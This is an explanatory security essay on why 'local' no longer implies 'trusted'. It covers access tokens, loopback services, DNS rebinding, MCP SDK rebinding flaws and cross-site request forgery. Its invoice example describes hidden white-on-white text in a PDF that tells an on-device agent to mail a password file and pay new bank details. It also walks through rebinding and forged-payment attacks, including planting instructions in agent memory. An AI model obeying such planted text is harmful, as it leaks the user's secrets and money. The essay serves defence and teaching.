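# Why "local" no longer means "trusted" when an AI agent reads untrusted content

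## What "local" means on a computer, and why it was taken for "the user"

Much of the software on a personal computer doesn't distinguish between the machine and its owner. A program will often carry out a request from another program on the same machine without checking who wanted it, and will often treat a file on the local disk as the owner's own. The reasoning is that whatever is on the machine comes from the user, acts for the user, and so may use the user's authority. This reasoning has no standard name, so we call it "local-trust inference" here. Engineers relied on it long before AI, and attacks through web browsers and downloaded files had already shown it to be unreliable before AI agents arrived.

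An on-device agent is a program on the user's computer in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. It reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote, and it usually acts with the user's permissions. Whether "local" can still be taken to mean "the user" for such an agent depends on some fairly ordinary mechanisms, most of them decades old.

### Accounts, processes and the loopback

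A process is a running program. Every process runs under a user account, the identity to which the operating system attaches permissions. Windows attaches them using an object called an access token. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, Windows checks the user's password at logon, then produces a token that holds the account's identity, groups and privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy of the token, which Windows checks when the process tries to open a protected file.

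The token doesn't record why a program makes a request. If a user can read a file of passwords, so can the user's text editor and a game the user just installed. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does without the request having to name it.

So the operating system separates accounts firmly, but it separates the programs inside one account much less firmly. Microsoft publishes a list of the Windows security boundaries whose breaches it intends to fix. (A trust boundary, the more general term, is a line where a system must check what crosses because it trusts the two sides differently.) One boundary on the list keeps each user out of other users' data. Another keeps an "unauthorized" process out of other processes, but two programs that the same person launched normally have the authorisation. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*,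 from Microsoft's Edge team, says that most desktop systems separate processes very loosely, and that on Windows an ordinary application can run its own code inside another application at the same privilege level with three system calls.

Programs on the same machine often need to talk to each other, and the computer's networking software is a convenient way to do it. A computer reaches itself through a network address called the loopback, or localhost, which is usually 127.0.0.1. IETF's *Unicast Use of the Formerly Special-Cased 127/8* recounts that Joy and Leffler chose that address in 1983 for the code that became 4.2BSD, an early version of Unix. According to *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010), a packet sent to any address beginning with 127 loops back inside the machine, and no such address legitimately appears on any network.

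A local service is a program that accepts requests from other programs on the same machine, usually over the loopback interface. A developer's test database or an accounting package may work this way. If a connection comes from the loopback address 127.0.0.1, some program on the same machine opened it. The address doesn't identify that program or even the account it runs under, since every account can normally use the loopback interface.

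Browsers complicate the assumption that a local process acts for the user, because a browser runs locally but executes code from elsewhere. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, begins by observing that such programs act "on behalf of remote parties". In security terms, a browser serves many principals. A principal is a party on whose authority a request is made, such as a user, a website or an agent. The browser tells websites apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Moving a site from http to https, or from port 80 to port 8080, changes its origin. The browser's same-origin policy prevents a script from one origin from reading another origin's data.

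As Barth explains, browsers generally forbid reading across origins but permit sending, partly because blocking all requests from one site to another would also break hyperlinks. Even so, the rule shows that browser makers accepted long ago that a process running on the user's machine is not necessarily acting for the user.

### The inference in three premises

Spelled out, the local-trust inference goes like this:

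1. Whatever arrives over the loopback, or lies on the local disk, comes from this machine.
2. Whatever comes from this machine, the user started or put there.
3. Whatever the user started acts only on the user's wishes.

Therefore it may use the user's authority.

Hardly anybody argues outright that "local" means "trusted". The assumption is built into default settings, and W3C's *Secure Contexts* (2023), a draft standard for which web pages may use sensitive browser features such as the camera, is one of the few documents that states part of it. The standard rates https sites "potentially trustworthy" because they arrive over an encrypted and authenticated connection. It gives the same rating to loopback addresses and, by default, to files on the local disk. The table in MDN's *Secure contexts*, a guide for web developers, shows that http on localhost passes the test while an ordinary http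 site fails.

W3C trusts files because they appear to have travelled securely from the disk to the browser, and because trusting them is convenient for developers. It concedes that this carries risk and lets stricter browsers exclude files. Some systems look up the name "localhost" on the outside network instead of resolving it internally, so a browser may trust the name only if it ensures that the name always resolves to the loopback address.

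All of this concerns delivery. The standard calls data "trustworthy" if nobody tampered with it on the way, so forged data that arrives intact still qualifies. The problem is in the step from premise 1 to premise 2, where "comes from" changes meaning. In premise 1 it means where the data was a moment ago, but in premise 2 it has to mean who is responsible for the data. A downloaded file was on the local machine a moment ago, but someone else may be entirely responsible for its contents.

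Browser makers know that a local file may have come from the web. The Microsoft Edge team's post notes that the Downloads folder is not a protected directory and that browsers are supposed to be able to save files from the web there. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* says that downloading a file is not a security decision, but running it is. That distinction is reasonable as long as a file does nothing until somebody runs it.

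### The case for leaving local requests alone

The best argument for the inference is that when the three premises fail, the user's security has usually been compromised already, so extra checks add very little protection.

Chromium's developers exclude "physically-local" attacks from the threats that Chrome tries to resist, because someone who can log in as the user, or run software with the privileges of the user's account, can replace programs, change configuration files, and read and send away any data the account owns. No application can defend itself against that. The developers give the same answer for a machine that a remote attacker has infected, since the attacker's code, running under the user's account, can do whatever the user can do. The first of Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, which date from 2000, is a similar warning that running a stranger's program gives the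 stranger as much control of the computer as the person who ran it has.

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, regularly turns down vulnerability reports on this ground. In The Old New Thing's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2024), the report concerned an attacker who takes over a program by altering its memory. To do so, the attacker in the demonstration first needed total control of that program. A reader, Simon Farnsworth, set out the general pattern in a comment below the post:

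- The attacker already has permission to do a certain thing.
- Some component cannot do that thing unless a party with that permission modifies it.
- The attacker modifies the component, and then reports the component as vulnerable.

The attacker gains nothing from the last step, because they could have done the same thing directly. Such reports keep arriving. Chen made the same argument again under the same title in The Old New Thing (2026), this time about administrators who can switch off security settings.

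This argument applies to an accounting service that accepts any request over the loopback. If malicious software is already running in the user's account, it may well be able to copy the accounting files straight from the disk, or wait for the user to open the accounts and act then. A password prompt between local programs and the service would annoy the user every day and delay this attacker only a little. The argument is right under that assumption, and anyone who proposes new checks on local requests needs to address it.

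### How an on-device agent works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines an agent as a loop that uses a model together with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings. Tools are functions, such as reading a file or sending a message, that the surrounding program runs when the model's output calls for them. Willison points out that the most powerful tools execute code, for instance by passing commands to the computer's terminal. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), often by way of a local service.

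In each turn of the loop, the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given for choosing its next action, whoever wrote it. At the start, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model then produces text. If that text names a tool and supplies arguments, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again from the longer context. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle for the coding agent Claude Code. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that the loop usually ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

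By default, the agent's tools run as ordinary processes in the user's account, each with a copy of the user's token. Whatever a tool reads is added as text to the same context as the user's request. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in content the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

### An invoice in the Downloads folder

Suppose a user receives an invoice for 1,200 euros, saves the PDF to the Downloads folder, and asks an agent to record it and pay it. The agent can read files, send mail and call an accounting service that listens on the loopback interface. Somebody has hidden instructions in the PDF, in white letters on a white page, to mail a file of passwords to an outside address and pay the invoice using new bank details.

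If the agent complies, every existing check passes. The operating system compares the token with the permissions on the password file and finds that the user may read it. The mail account accepts the message because the agent is using the user's login. The accounting service makes the payment because the request comes from 127.0.0.1. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security, opens with a similar scenario, in which hidden instructions in a bug report lead a coding agent to leak a developer's cloud credentials. Each step goes through as "an ordinary local action", and the logs show only tool calls that look legitimate.

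The new bank details in the PDF are harder to spot than the demand to mail out passwords. Mailing out passwords has nothing to do with paying an invoice, and a user who watched it happen would stop it. But the user did ask the agent to pay, and an invoice is where people expect to find the account number.

People may call an AI agent "local" because its model runs on the user's machine, because its tools act there, or because the text it reads was written by someone at that machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) calls OpenAI's Codex CLI a "local software agent" because it operates on the user's machine, although its model ordinarily runs on OpenAI's servers.

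Where the model runs matters for privacy because it determines whether the user's documents leave the laptop, but it has little to do with authority. If the model moved from a data centre to the laptop, the hidden text would still be there and the agent could still obey it. Where the tools run determines what a mistake can affect. Of the systems that Chen and colleagues list, Cursor is a desktop agent and Devin works in the cloud, so an agent obeying the same hidden text would have different files and services within reach in each case.

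Authorship is a separate matter. In the example, the tools and the file are local, but whoever wrote the hidden text may be a thousand kilometres away. The user started the agent and saved the PDF, so premise 2 is literally true of both. But the user did not write the hidden instructions, so premise 3, that the agent acts only on the user's wishes, is false.

### Why the argument about malware does not cover the invoice

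Farnsworth's pattern starts with an attacker who already has permission to do the thing, but the author of the invoice has no such permission. That person has no account on the laptop and no program running there, and could not read the password file directly. The permission belongs to the agent, a legitimate program that the user deliberately installed from a maker they had reason to trust. Farnsworth's conclusion therefore doesn't follow here, and a check between the PDF's text and the agent's action can stop something that the outsider has no other way to do.

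Raymond Chen reasons similarly in a 2024 post on The Old New Thing, where he places the real flaw in whichever component let the attacker in. Here, that component is the agent, which lets the attacker in when it treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

The vendors who make the argument about malware also recognise this case. Chromium's developers ask people to report hidden instructions that cause unintended actions or leak information, because these may be vulnerabilities. They do not count it as a vulnerability when a web page merely influences what Chrome's AI features write. In June 2026 Microsoft researchers described an attack on AutoGen Studio, the company's prototype for building agents. They wrote that once an agent can both browse the open web and reach privileged services on the same machine, "localhost stops being a trust boundary".

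One reasonable objection is that an agent under a stranger's direction is effectively malware, so the old argument still applies. How far this is true depends on the agent's tools. The agent in the example can read files, send mail and make accounting requests, but it cannot record keystrokes or rewrite the accounting program, so checking who receives the mail or the money would limit the harm. If the same agent also has a tool that runs any command, an attacker can use the hidden text to make it write a new program and launch it under the user's account. The attacker is then through Chen's hatchway, and a check inside the accounting service protects very little. For an agent of that kind, either the check has to come before the command runs, or the agent has to run under an account with less than the user's full authority.

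## DNS rebinding: how a remote page comes to speak to a local service

DNS rebinding is an attack that lets a website reach internal services using only a visitor's browser, and it has been possible since 1996. It doesn't require an AI agent, unlike the attack in which a stranger hid text in the invoice to reach the accounting service.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns host names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers connect to. A domain's owner chooses the addresses its names point to and can change them at any time. In DNS rebinding, an attacker points a name first at their own web server and then at a machine they could not otherwise reach, such as the visitor's own computer. Under the same-origin policy, the browser compares host names, not numeric addresses, so it treats both machines as the same site.

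### One name, two addresses

Suppose the accounting service listens at 127.0.0.1 on port 8080 and requires no password. The attacker owns the domain attacker.example and runs a web server at 203.0.113.7.

1. The user opens a page at http://attacker.example:8080, perhaps without noticing, because it sits inside an advertisement. The browser looks up the name. The attacker's DNS server returns 203.0.113.7, along with a "time to live" of a second or so, after which the browser should look the name up again.
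2. The browser fetches the page from 203.0.113.7 and runs the script in it.
3. The script waits, then requests something else from attacker.example:8080. The browser looks the name up again, and this time the attacker's DNS server returns 127.0.0.1.
4. The browser connects to port 8080 on the user's own machine. The accounting service replies with, say, a list of unpaid invoices.
5. The scheme, host name and port all match those of the page, so the browser hands the reply to the script, which sends it to the attacker.

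The attacker serves the page on port 8080 because the port is part of the origin. Rebinding lets the script read each reply, which the same-origin policy would otherwise prevent, and use it to write the next request.

*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) points out that the attacker only gives valid answers about a domain they own. The attacker therefore doesn't have to break into a DNS server. DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS records, doesn't help, since the attacker can legitimately sign the records for their own domain.

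The accounting service received a connection from 127.0.0.1. Premises 1 and 2 of the local-trust inference are true, because the request came from this machine and the user started the browser. Premise 3 is false, because a stranger's script running in that browser determined the contents of the request.

The argument about malware doesn't apply here, just as it didn't with the invoice. A script in a web page can't open the user's files or start programs, and rebinding gives it access to a service it couldn't otherwise use.

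Browsers store cookies, including login cookies, by host name. In step 4 the browser therefore sends any cookies it holds for attacker.example, but none from the user's sessions with the accounting service. If the service required a login, the script's requests would be unauthenticated. So rebinding mostly threatens services that accept a request because of the address it came from, as a service does when its developer relied on the local-trust inference.

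### The Java flaw of 1996

The first version of the attack used Java, which Sun Microsystems released in 1995. Netscape Navigator 2.0 let a web page include an applet, a small Java program that the browser downloaded and ran. An applet with unrestricted network access could attack other machines in the visitor's office, so Java let an applet connect only to the server it came from.

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, considered the rule sound but found a hole in how Java enforced it. Java looked up all the addresses for the name of the applet's own server, then all the addresses for the name the applet wanted to reach. If any address appeared in both lists, Java allowed the connection. Comparing lists was reasonable in itself, because one name can lead to several machines that provide the same service.

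An attacker could defeat this check because the applet chose the second name. If it chose a name in the attacker's own domain, the attacker's DNS server supplied the second list. *Jumping the Firewall*, from Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's 1999 book *Securing Java*, gives an example. The attacker's web server is at 172.16.16.16, and the target machine, inside a company's network, is at 10.10.10.2. Someone at the company visits the attacker's page, and the applet asks to connect to bogus.attacker.org. The attacker's DNS server returns two addresses for that name, 10.10.10.2 and 172.16.16.16. Java finds 172.16.16.16 in both lists, treats the two names as the same machine, and allows the connection. It then connects to the first address in the second list, which is 10.10.10.2.

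Many companies relied on a firewall to block connections from outside and had little protection behind it. The applet connected from an employee's computer inside the firewall, so a firewall that filtered only incoming traffic did not stop it. Dean and colleagues built a working applet that used an old flaw in a mail program to run commands on a machine of their choice.

Steve Gibbons had described the same problem to Sun about four weeks before the Princeton researchers announced it, but Sun fixed it only after *USA Today* reported the story. With the fix, Java recorded the numeric address an applet came from and let the applet connect only to that address. McGraw and Felten called this a "simple and complete solution". Java no longer used the attacker's list to decide which connections to allow, and the fix worked as long as Java could reliably identify where the applet had come from. In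 slides from October, Bellovin (1996) still listed Java's reliance on DNS for enforcement among the language's threats.

### What thirty dollars of advertising could reach

By 2001 researchers had worked out the variant in the walkthrough above, in which the address changes between two lookups. It needs only an ordinary script, not an applet. Nobody had measured how many browsers were open to rebinding or what an attack would cost until Jackson and colleagues did so in 2007, for a conference paper that they later expanded into the journal version.

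Researchers bought space on an advertising network for three nights in April 2007, bidding 50 cents per thousand views and spending $10 a night. The advertisement was a small program for Flash Player, a browser plug-in for animation and video that most people then had. One machine in the researchers' laboratory acted as the attacker and another as the target. When a browser displayed the advertisement, the program tried to use rebinding to fetch a document from the target through the visitor's computer, without the visitor having to click on anything.

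After discarding some faulty data, the team had 50,951 views from 44,924 addresses. The attack worked on 30,636 of the views, about 60%, and let the team use 27,480 different addresses. Each view cost $0.0005, and 54% of views produced a new address. To get 100,000 addresses, an attacker would therefore need about 185,000 views, which would cost roughly $93. The paper's best-known claim, that an attacker could hijack 100,000 addresses for less than $100, comes from this calculation.

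The paper's other well-known figure, that nearly 90% of the browsers were vulnerable, includes every browser with a plug-in that the team knew how to exploit, whereas the 60% includes only attacks that succeeded. The team suspected that firewalls, very short visits and disabled plug-ins explained most of the gap.

The access was usually brief, because it ended when the visitor left the page. Half the successful attacks lasted no more than 32 seconds, though a quarter lasted more than four minutes and a few over a day. The researchers had set up the target server themselves, so the experiment did not test how many visitors had something worth attacking on their own loopback. But the paper notes that an attacker can aim the same technique at the visitor's own machine, where the connection comes from localhost and bypasses software firewalls.

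### Why pinning a name to one address failed

Browser makers already had a defence called DNS pinning. The browser keeps using the first address it found for a name for a fixed period, even if the DNS answer has a shorter time to live. In the walkthrough, pinning would stop the attack at step 3, because the browser would keep connecting to 203.0.113.7.

Jackson and colleagues measured how long rebinding took in the main browsers and plug-ins of the day. LiveConnect, listed in the table, was a feature of Firefox and Opera that let a page's scripts use Java directly.

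| Browser or plug-in | How long it pinned a name | Time to rebind |
|---|---|---|
| LiveConnect, Java already running | Kept its own pins, separate from the browser's | 0.05 seconds |
| Flash Player 9 | Did not pin | 0.2 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 6 and 7 | 30 minutes | 1 second |
| Firefox 1.5 and 2 | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 second |
| Safari 3 | 1 second | 1 second |
| LiveConnect, Java not yet running | Kept its own pins, separate from the browser's | 1.3 seconds |
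| Opera 9 | About 12 minutes | 4 seconds |

Internet Explorer pinned each hostname to an IP address for half an hour, but the attack still took one second because browsers dropped the pin when a connection failed. They did this so that visitors could immediately reach a spare server when a website's server failed and the site moved to another address. An attacker controls their own server, so they can make a connection fail whenever they like.

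Plug-ins made the problem worse because each could keep its own record of which name went with which address. An attacker could get the browser to pin attacker.example to one machine and Java to pin it to another. The 1996 fix failed in a similar way. Java could remember an applet's source address only if it had fetched the applet directly from there. If an office sent its web traffic through a proxy, the proxy fetched the applet instead. Java then had to look up the name again when the applet opened a connection, and the attacker could return a different address.

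Sharing one record among the browser and all its plug-ins would have closed that gap, but browser makers were reluctant to change the interface that plug-ins depended on. Strict pinning also blocks legitimate address changes. When an employee connects to the company's private network from home, a company name that led to a public address a minute ago may now need to lead to an internal one, and to a browser this change looks the same as rebinding.

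Jackson and colleagues looked for a compromise that would let a host name move only among closely neighbouring addresses. They checked 336 host names used by the hundred most visited English-language sites and found that 42% had more than one address. For those names, a browser could use 81% of the addresses on average under the looser rule, compared with 16% under strict pinning. An attacker would then need a server on the same small network as the target, which is much harder to arrange. The browser still had to apply the rule in every plug-in and in its cache, where a script saved from the attacker's server could otherwise run after the name had moved.

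Browsers have since dropped Flash and Java applets, so the fastest attacks in the table no longer work. The conflict between security and availability remains. GitHub describes browsers' caching of DNS answers as a "far from perfect" defence, and explains that results vary with the browser and the operating system. Any single rebinding attempt is therefore unreliable, but a page can keep trying for as long as the tab is open, and GitHub notes that free tools now automate the work. This gives developers more reason to worry about rebinding than its reputation for unreliability suggests.

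Another approach is to filter DNS answers before they reach the browser. Jackson and colleagues wrote dnswall, a program of about 300 lines that blocks any answer that resolves an outside name to an internal address, and several makers of open-source firewalls adopted the idea. Software on the user's own machine can also block answers that point to the loopback address. These filters help, but only when they can inspect the answer. Hazhirpasand, Ale Ebrahim and Nierstrasz, in *Stopping DNS Rebinding Attacks in the Browser*, tested the defences proposed in earlier studies and found that none could entirely stop the attack, partly because encryption now hides network traffic from inspection.

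### Why checking the Host header works

The most dependable defence, and one of the simplest, is for the local service to check each request's Host header, which names the server the client wants. The service can do this without help from the browser maker or the network. HTTP/1.1, a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, requires the header in every request, and web hosting companies use it to run many sites at one address.

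In step 4 of the walkthrough, the browser connects to 127.0.0.1, but the Host header contains attacker.example because the script requested that name. The accounting service can compare the header with the names it expects, which for a loopback service are usually just localhost, 127.0.0.1 and the equivalent IPv6 address. Since attacker.example isn't one of them, the service refuses the request.

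The attacker can't get past a Host header check by choosing a different name. To read the reply, the script has to use the name its page came from, and that name appears in the Host header and fails the check. If the script requests localhost instead, the header passes, but the browser withholds the reply because localhost is a different origin from attacker.example. The script can't alter the header either, because browsers don't let scripts set it.

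Checking the Host header works only if the browser fills it in truthfully. Older versions of Flash and Java had flaws that let a page forge it, so Jackson and colleagues recommended the check only once the plug-in makers had fixed them. They also pointed out that some devices have no record of their own names. A home router, for instance, often has no record of the name its owner will type to reach the settings page. A program that listens only on the loopback interface doesn't have this problem, and adding the check takes a few lines of code.

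### Transmission and Blizzard, 2018

Developers of local services mostly didn't add it. In January 2018, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero security team published two examples within a couple of weeks.

One was Transmission, a program for downloading files over the BitTorrent network. Its background process accepts commands on port 9091, by default only from the same machine. The developers had realised that web pages could send commands to that port, and had added a safeguard. Ormandy (2018) explains in *transmission* that a client had to read a secret value from one of the service's replies and include it in a header with each command. A page from another origin can't read the reply, so it can't learn the value.

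After rebinding, the browser treats the background process as part of the page's own site, so the page's script can read the reply and collect the secret like any other client. The script can then change Transmission's settings so that the program runs a command the attacker chooses. Ormandy confirmed that the attack worked in Chrome and Firefox, on Windows and Linux, and sent the developers a patch.

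Transmission's safeguard was reasonable if the same-origin policy held, but it gave no protection otherwise, because the service gave the secret to anyone who could read a reply. A secret delivered another way, such as through a file that only the user's account can open, would still have protected the service against rebinding.

The second program was the update agent that Blizzard Entertainment installs with its games, including World of Warcraft and Overwatch. The Hacker News (2018) put the games' audience at half a billion people a month. The agent listened on port 1120 for commands to install, remove and update software. It used its own scheme to check that commands came from a legitimate source. But according to Security Affairs, it did not check which host name the client had asked for, and Ormandy showed that a website could use rebinding to send it commands.

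TechTarget's *Blizzard security flaw should put game developers on notice* reports that an update to Blizzard's agent checked the program making each request against a list of forbidden programs. Ormandy took this for a silent and inadequate fix and published the flaw. Blizzard replied that the list was old code, never meant as the solution, and that it was already testing a check of the Host header. The list would have been a poor substitute for that check, because in a rebinding attack the program making the request is the user's ordinary browser.

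### The software kits for AI agents

Seven years later, the same flaw turned up in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent. When both run on one machine, the agent's program can start the server and exchange text with it through standard input and output. MCP calls this the stdio transport, and it opens no port for a web page to reach. Alternatively, the server can listen for HTTP requests on the loopback interface, as Transmission does.

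Many developers build MCP servers with an official kit for their programming language, so the kit's default settings carry over into many products. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that the TypeScript and Python kits included protection against rebinding but left it off by default. Unless the developer had turned it on, a malicious website could use the tools of any server that ran over HTTP on localhost without authentication, a setup that MCP's own guidance advises against. Version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit and version 1.23.0 of the Python kit turned the protection on for servers that developers create in the standard way on localhost. Developers with custom setups still had to add it themselves.

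The other languages followed over the next eight months:

- The Go kit also left its protection off by default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), published on 1 April.
- The Java kit had no check at all before version 1.0.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35568* (2026) warns that an attacker could call any tool "as if they were a locally running MCP connected AI agent".
- The Rust kit did not look at the Host header before version 1.4.0, which its maintainers released on 9 April. GitHub's *rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport has a DNS rebinding vulnerability* (2026) explains that the new version accepts only the three loopback names unless the developer adds others.
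- The Ruby kit looked at neither the Host header nor the Origin header, as GitHub's *MCP Ruby SDK* (2026) reported on 30 July.

Finished products had the flaw too. One was Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) records that versions before 0.0.40 did not check where requests came from, so a website could call the server's tools. RustSec traces the vulnerability in another product, dynoxide, to the Rust kit it depends on.

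The MCP specification had a rule to prevent DNS rebinding, but several of the official kits shipped without following it. The Java advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, quotes the specification's rule that servers "MUST validate the Origin header" to prevent this attack. The Origin header names the site whose page sent the request, and during rebinding it also contains the attacker's domain name. Jonathan Leitschuh, an independent security researcher, gave a conference talk on these attacks in April 2026. Its summary, in *MCPwned* (Leitschuh, 2026), calls rebinding a "widely overlooked" weakness in the specification. Developers did overlook it, but the specification is less to blame than this suggests.

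Compatibility is one reason for the weak defaults. A strict list of host names breaks any server that people reach through a name its developer didn't foresee. Secualive's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server that added a list of permitted host names in version 0.25.0. The list permits every name by default so that existing installations keep working. The server prints a warning at startup, but users who don't read it have no more protection than before.

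The consequences are also worse than for a download manager. The Rust advisory notes that MCP servers often run with the user's privileges and offer tools that write files or run commands, so a website that can call the tools may be able to run any code on the machine. Agents also keep records of their work. Wiz describes a 2025 flaw in a local service called Agent API, in which rebinding exposed the user's message history, potentially including secret keys and the contents of files.

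In the 2007 experiment, the attacker's access ended when the visitor closed the page, but some of the 2026 cases let an attacker leave instructions that the agent would still receive after the page was closed. Serena, a coding agent, starts a control panel on a fixed port with no password and no Host check. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49471* reports that a web page could use rebinding to write instructions into the agent's long-term memory, which Serena later reads. In August, The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) described a similar problem with Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. When NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw used Ollama on Windows, an attacker could use rebinding to plant lasting instructions in the model's configuration.

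Pluto Security found another case in a server that connects agents to Jupyter, a tool popular with data scientists. A page in one browser tab could redirect the assistant's live connection to a notebook without the user clicking anything. The server has had more than 400,000 downloads.

### A correct name and an unknown author

All these services could have stopped rebinding by checking the Host header. But the check establishes only which name the client asked for. If a browser asked for localhost, the request did not come from a page that had rebound its own name to the loopback address.

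Checking the Host header doesn't establish who wrote the request. A program other than a browser can set the header to any value, so malicious software on the same machine can pass the check by writing "localhost". The agent with the invoice also passes, without forging anything, because it contacts the accounting service by the service's proper name, as the agent's developer intended. The request it sends still contains the stranger's bank details.

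A web page can sometimes pass a Host header check without DNS rebinding. Unless the browser restricts pages' access to local addresses, a script on attacker.example can send a request directly to http://localhost:8080, and the Host header will be correct. The browser won't let the script read the reply, but the accounting service may already have made the payment by then.

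## Cross-site request forgery and the confused deputy

The developer of the accounting service might respond to that direct request by making users log in. A login alone would not stop the payment, because the user's browser may already be signed in and may send the attacker's request with the user's authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, written before the web existed.

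### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX.

Tymshare also wanted to know which language features its customers used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

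The company also kept its billing records in that directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds no single line of code to blame. The compiler couldn't block output to all other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there. It couldn't block output to SYSX either, since the programmers wrote the output code before anyone had thought of that name, and someone with rights in SYSX might legitimately want output there. A rule protecting only the file BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Hardy writes that the output code was correct at first and "became wrong when we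 added home files license".

The compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which applied. A request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the operating system checked it against all of the compiler's permissions. The fault lay in this arrangement, called ambient authority. GNU's short definition, *confused deputy*, traces the problem to separating designation from authorisation. At Tymshare, the customer designated the file and the compiler's licence authorised the write, and nothing required both to come from the same party.

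Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose whose authority to use before opening a file. If the compiler used the customer's authority, a request for BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two hats, and the system had permissions besides file access. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it.

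### One forged request, step by step

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the browser is the confused deputy, as the compiler was in the original example. Zeller and Felten (2008) define CSRF in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* as an attack in which a malicious website makes a user's browser do something unwanted on a site the user trusts.

Suppose the accounting service now requires a password, and the user's browser attaches cookies to every request, as browsers did for most of the web's history.

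1. The user signs in at http://localhost:8080. The service replies with a cookie containing a long random number that identifies the session. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with each later request, so that the user doesn't have to type the password again.
2. In another tab, the user opens a page on attacker.example. The page contains an invisible form addressed to http://localhost:8080/pay, with the attacker's account number and the sum of 1,200 euros already filled in. A line of script submits the form.
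3. The browser chooses cookies by where a request is going, whichever page triggered it. This request is going to localhost, so the browser attaches the session cookie.
4. The accounting service looks up the session, finds that it belongs to the user, and makes the payment.
5. The service replies with a confirmation, which the attacker's script can't read and doesn't need.

The attacker never sees the cookie. The service authenticates the browser correctly, since the cookie is genuine and came from the browser where the user signed in, but it wrongly treats this as evidence that the user wanted the payment. As at Tymshare, one party designated the action and another party's authority went with it. The attacker wrote the form, and the cookie came from the user's session. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the revised technical standard, includes a section on ambient authority in its security considerations.

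The same steps work against a website anywhere on the internet. In September 2008 Zeller and Felten announced such flaws in ING Direct, YouTube, MetaFilter and the *New York Times*. The flaw at ING Direct, a bank, let an attacker transfer money out of users' accounts (Willison, 2008, *29th September 2008*). All four sites had fixed their flaws by 1 October, according to *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* (Zeller, 2008).

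A forged request can exploit the user's network position as well as their cookies. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) points out that the request comes from the user's network address and can reach machines behind the user's firewall. The original accounting service had no password and trusted 127.0.0.1, so it was vulnerable to such requests.

They also describe the reverse attack, which they call login CSRF. The attacker's page submits a site's login form with the attacker's own name and password. The browser stores the resulting cookie, and the user unknowingly continues in the attacker's account, so the site attributes the user's actions to the attacker. On PayPal, a dishonest merchant could sign a customer in to the merchant's account just before the customer entered a credit card, and PayPal would add the card to that account. On a search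 engine, the attacker could later read the victim's searches in the account's search history.

### Repairs, and what each one assumes

The most common defense in 2008 was a secret token, the kind of safeguard Transmission used. The accounting service puts an unpredictable value in its payment form, where other sites' pages can't read it, and rejects any payment request that doesn't include it.

The token defense assumes that the same-origin policy holds, which DNS rebinding can bypass, and that the site doesn't leak the token. Barth and colleagues found that NoForge, a tool that added tokens to a site's pages automatically, added them to links to other websites too. On a forum that used NoForge, anyone who posted a link to their own site would have received the token of each user who clicked it. Developers also tended to leave login forms unprotected, because before login there is no session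 to tie a token to.

A service can instead check the Referer header, where the browser puts the address of the page that triggered the request. The check is simple, but the header is sometimes missing. A lenient site accepts requests without it, so an attacker can get past the check by making the browser leave it out. Facebook's login form was lenient in 2008, and an attacker could do this by sending the request from a page with an ftp address, for which the main browsers sent no Referer. A strict site rejects requests without the header, which blocks some honest users.

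To find out how many, Barth and colleagues bought advertisements on two networks from 5 to 8 April 2008, spending $100 on each. The advertisements appeared 283,945 times, to visitors at 163,767 different network addresses. Each time, the advertisement made the browser send a series of requests, in random order, to two servers in the researchers' laboratory. One server had supplied the advertisement, and the other had a different domain name. The requests used both plain HTTP and encrypted HTTPS, and the servers recorded whether the Referer header arrived.

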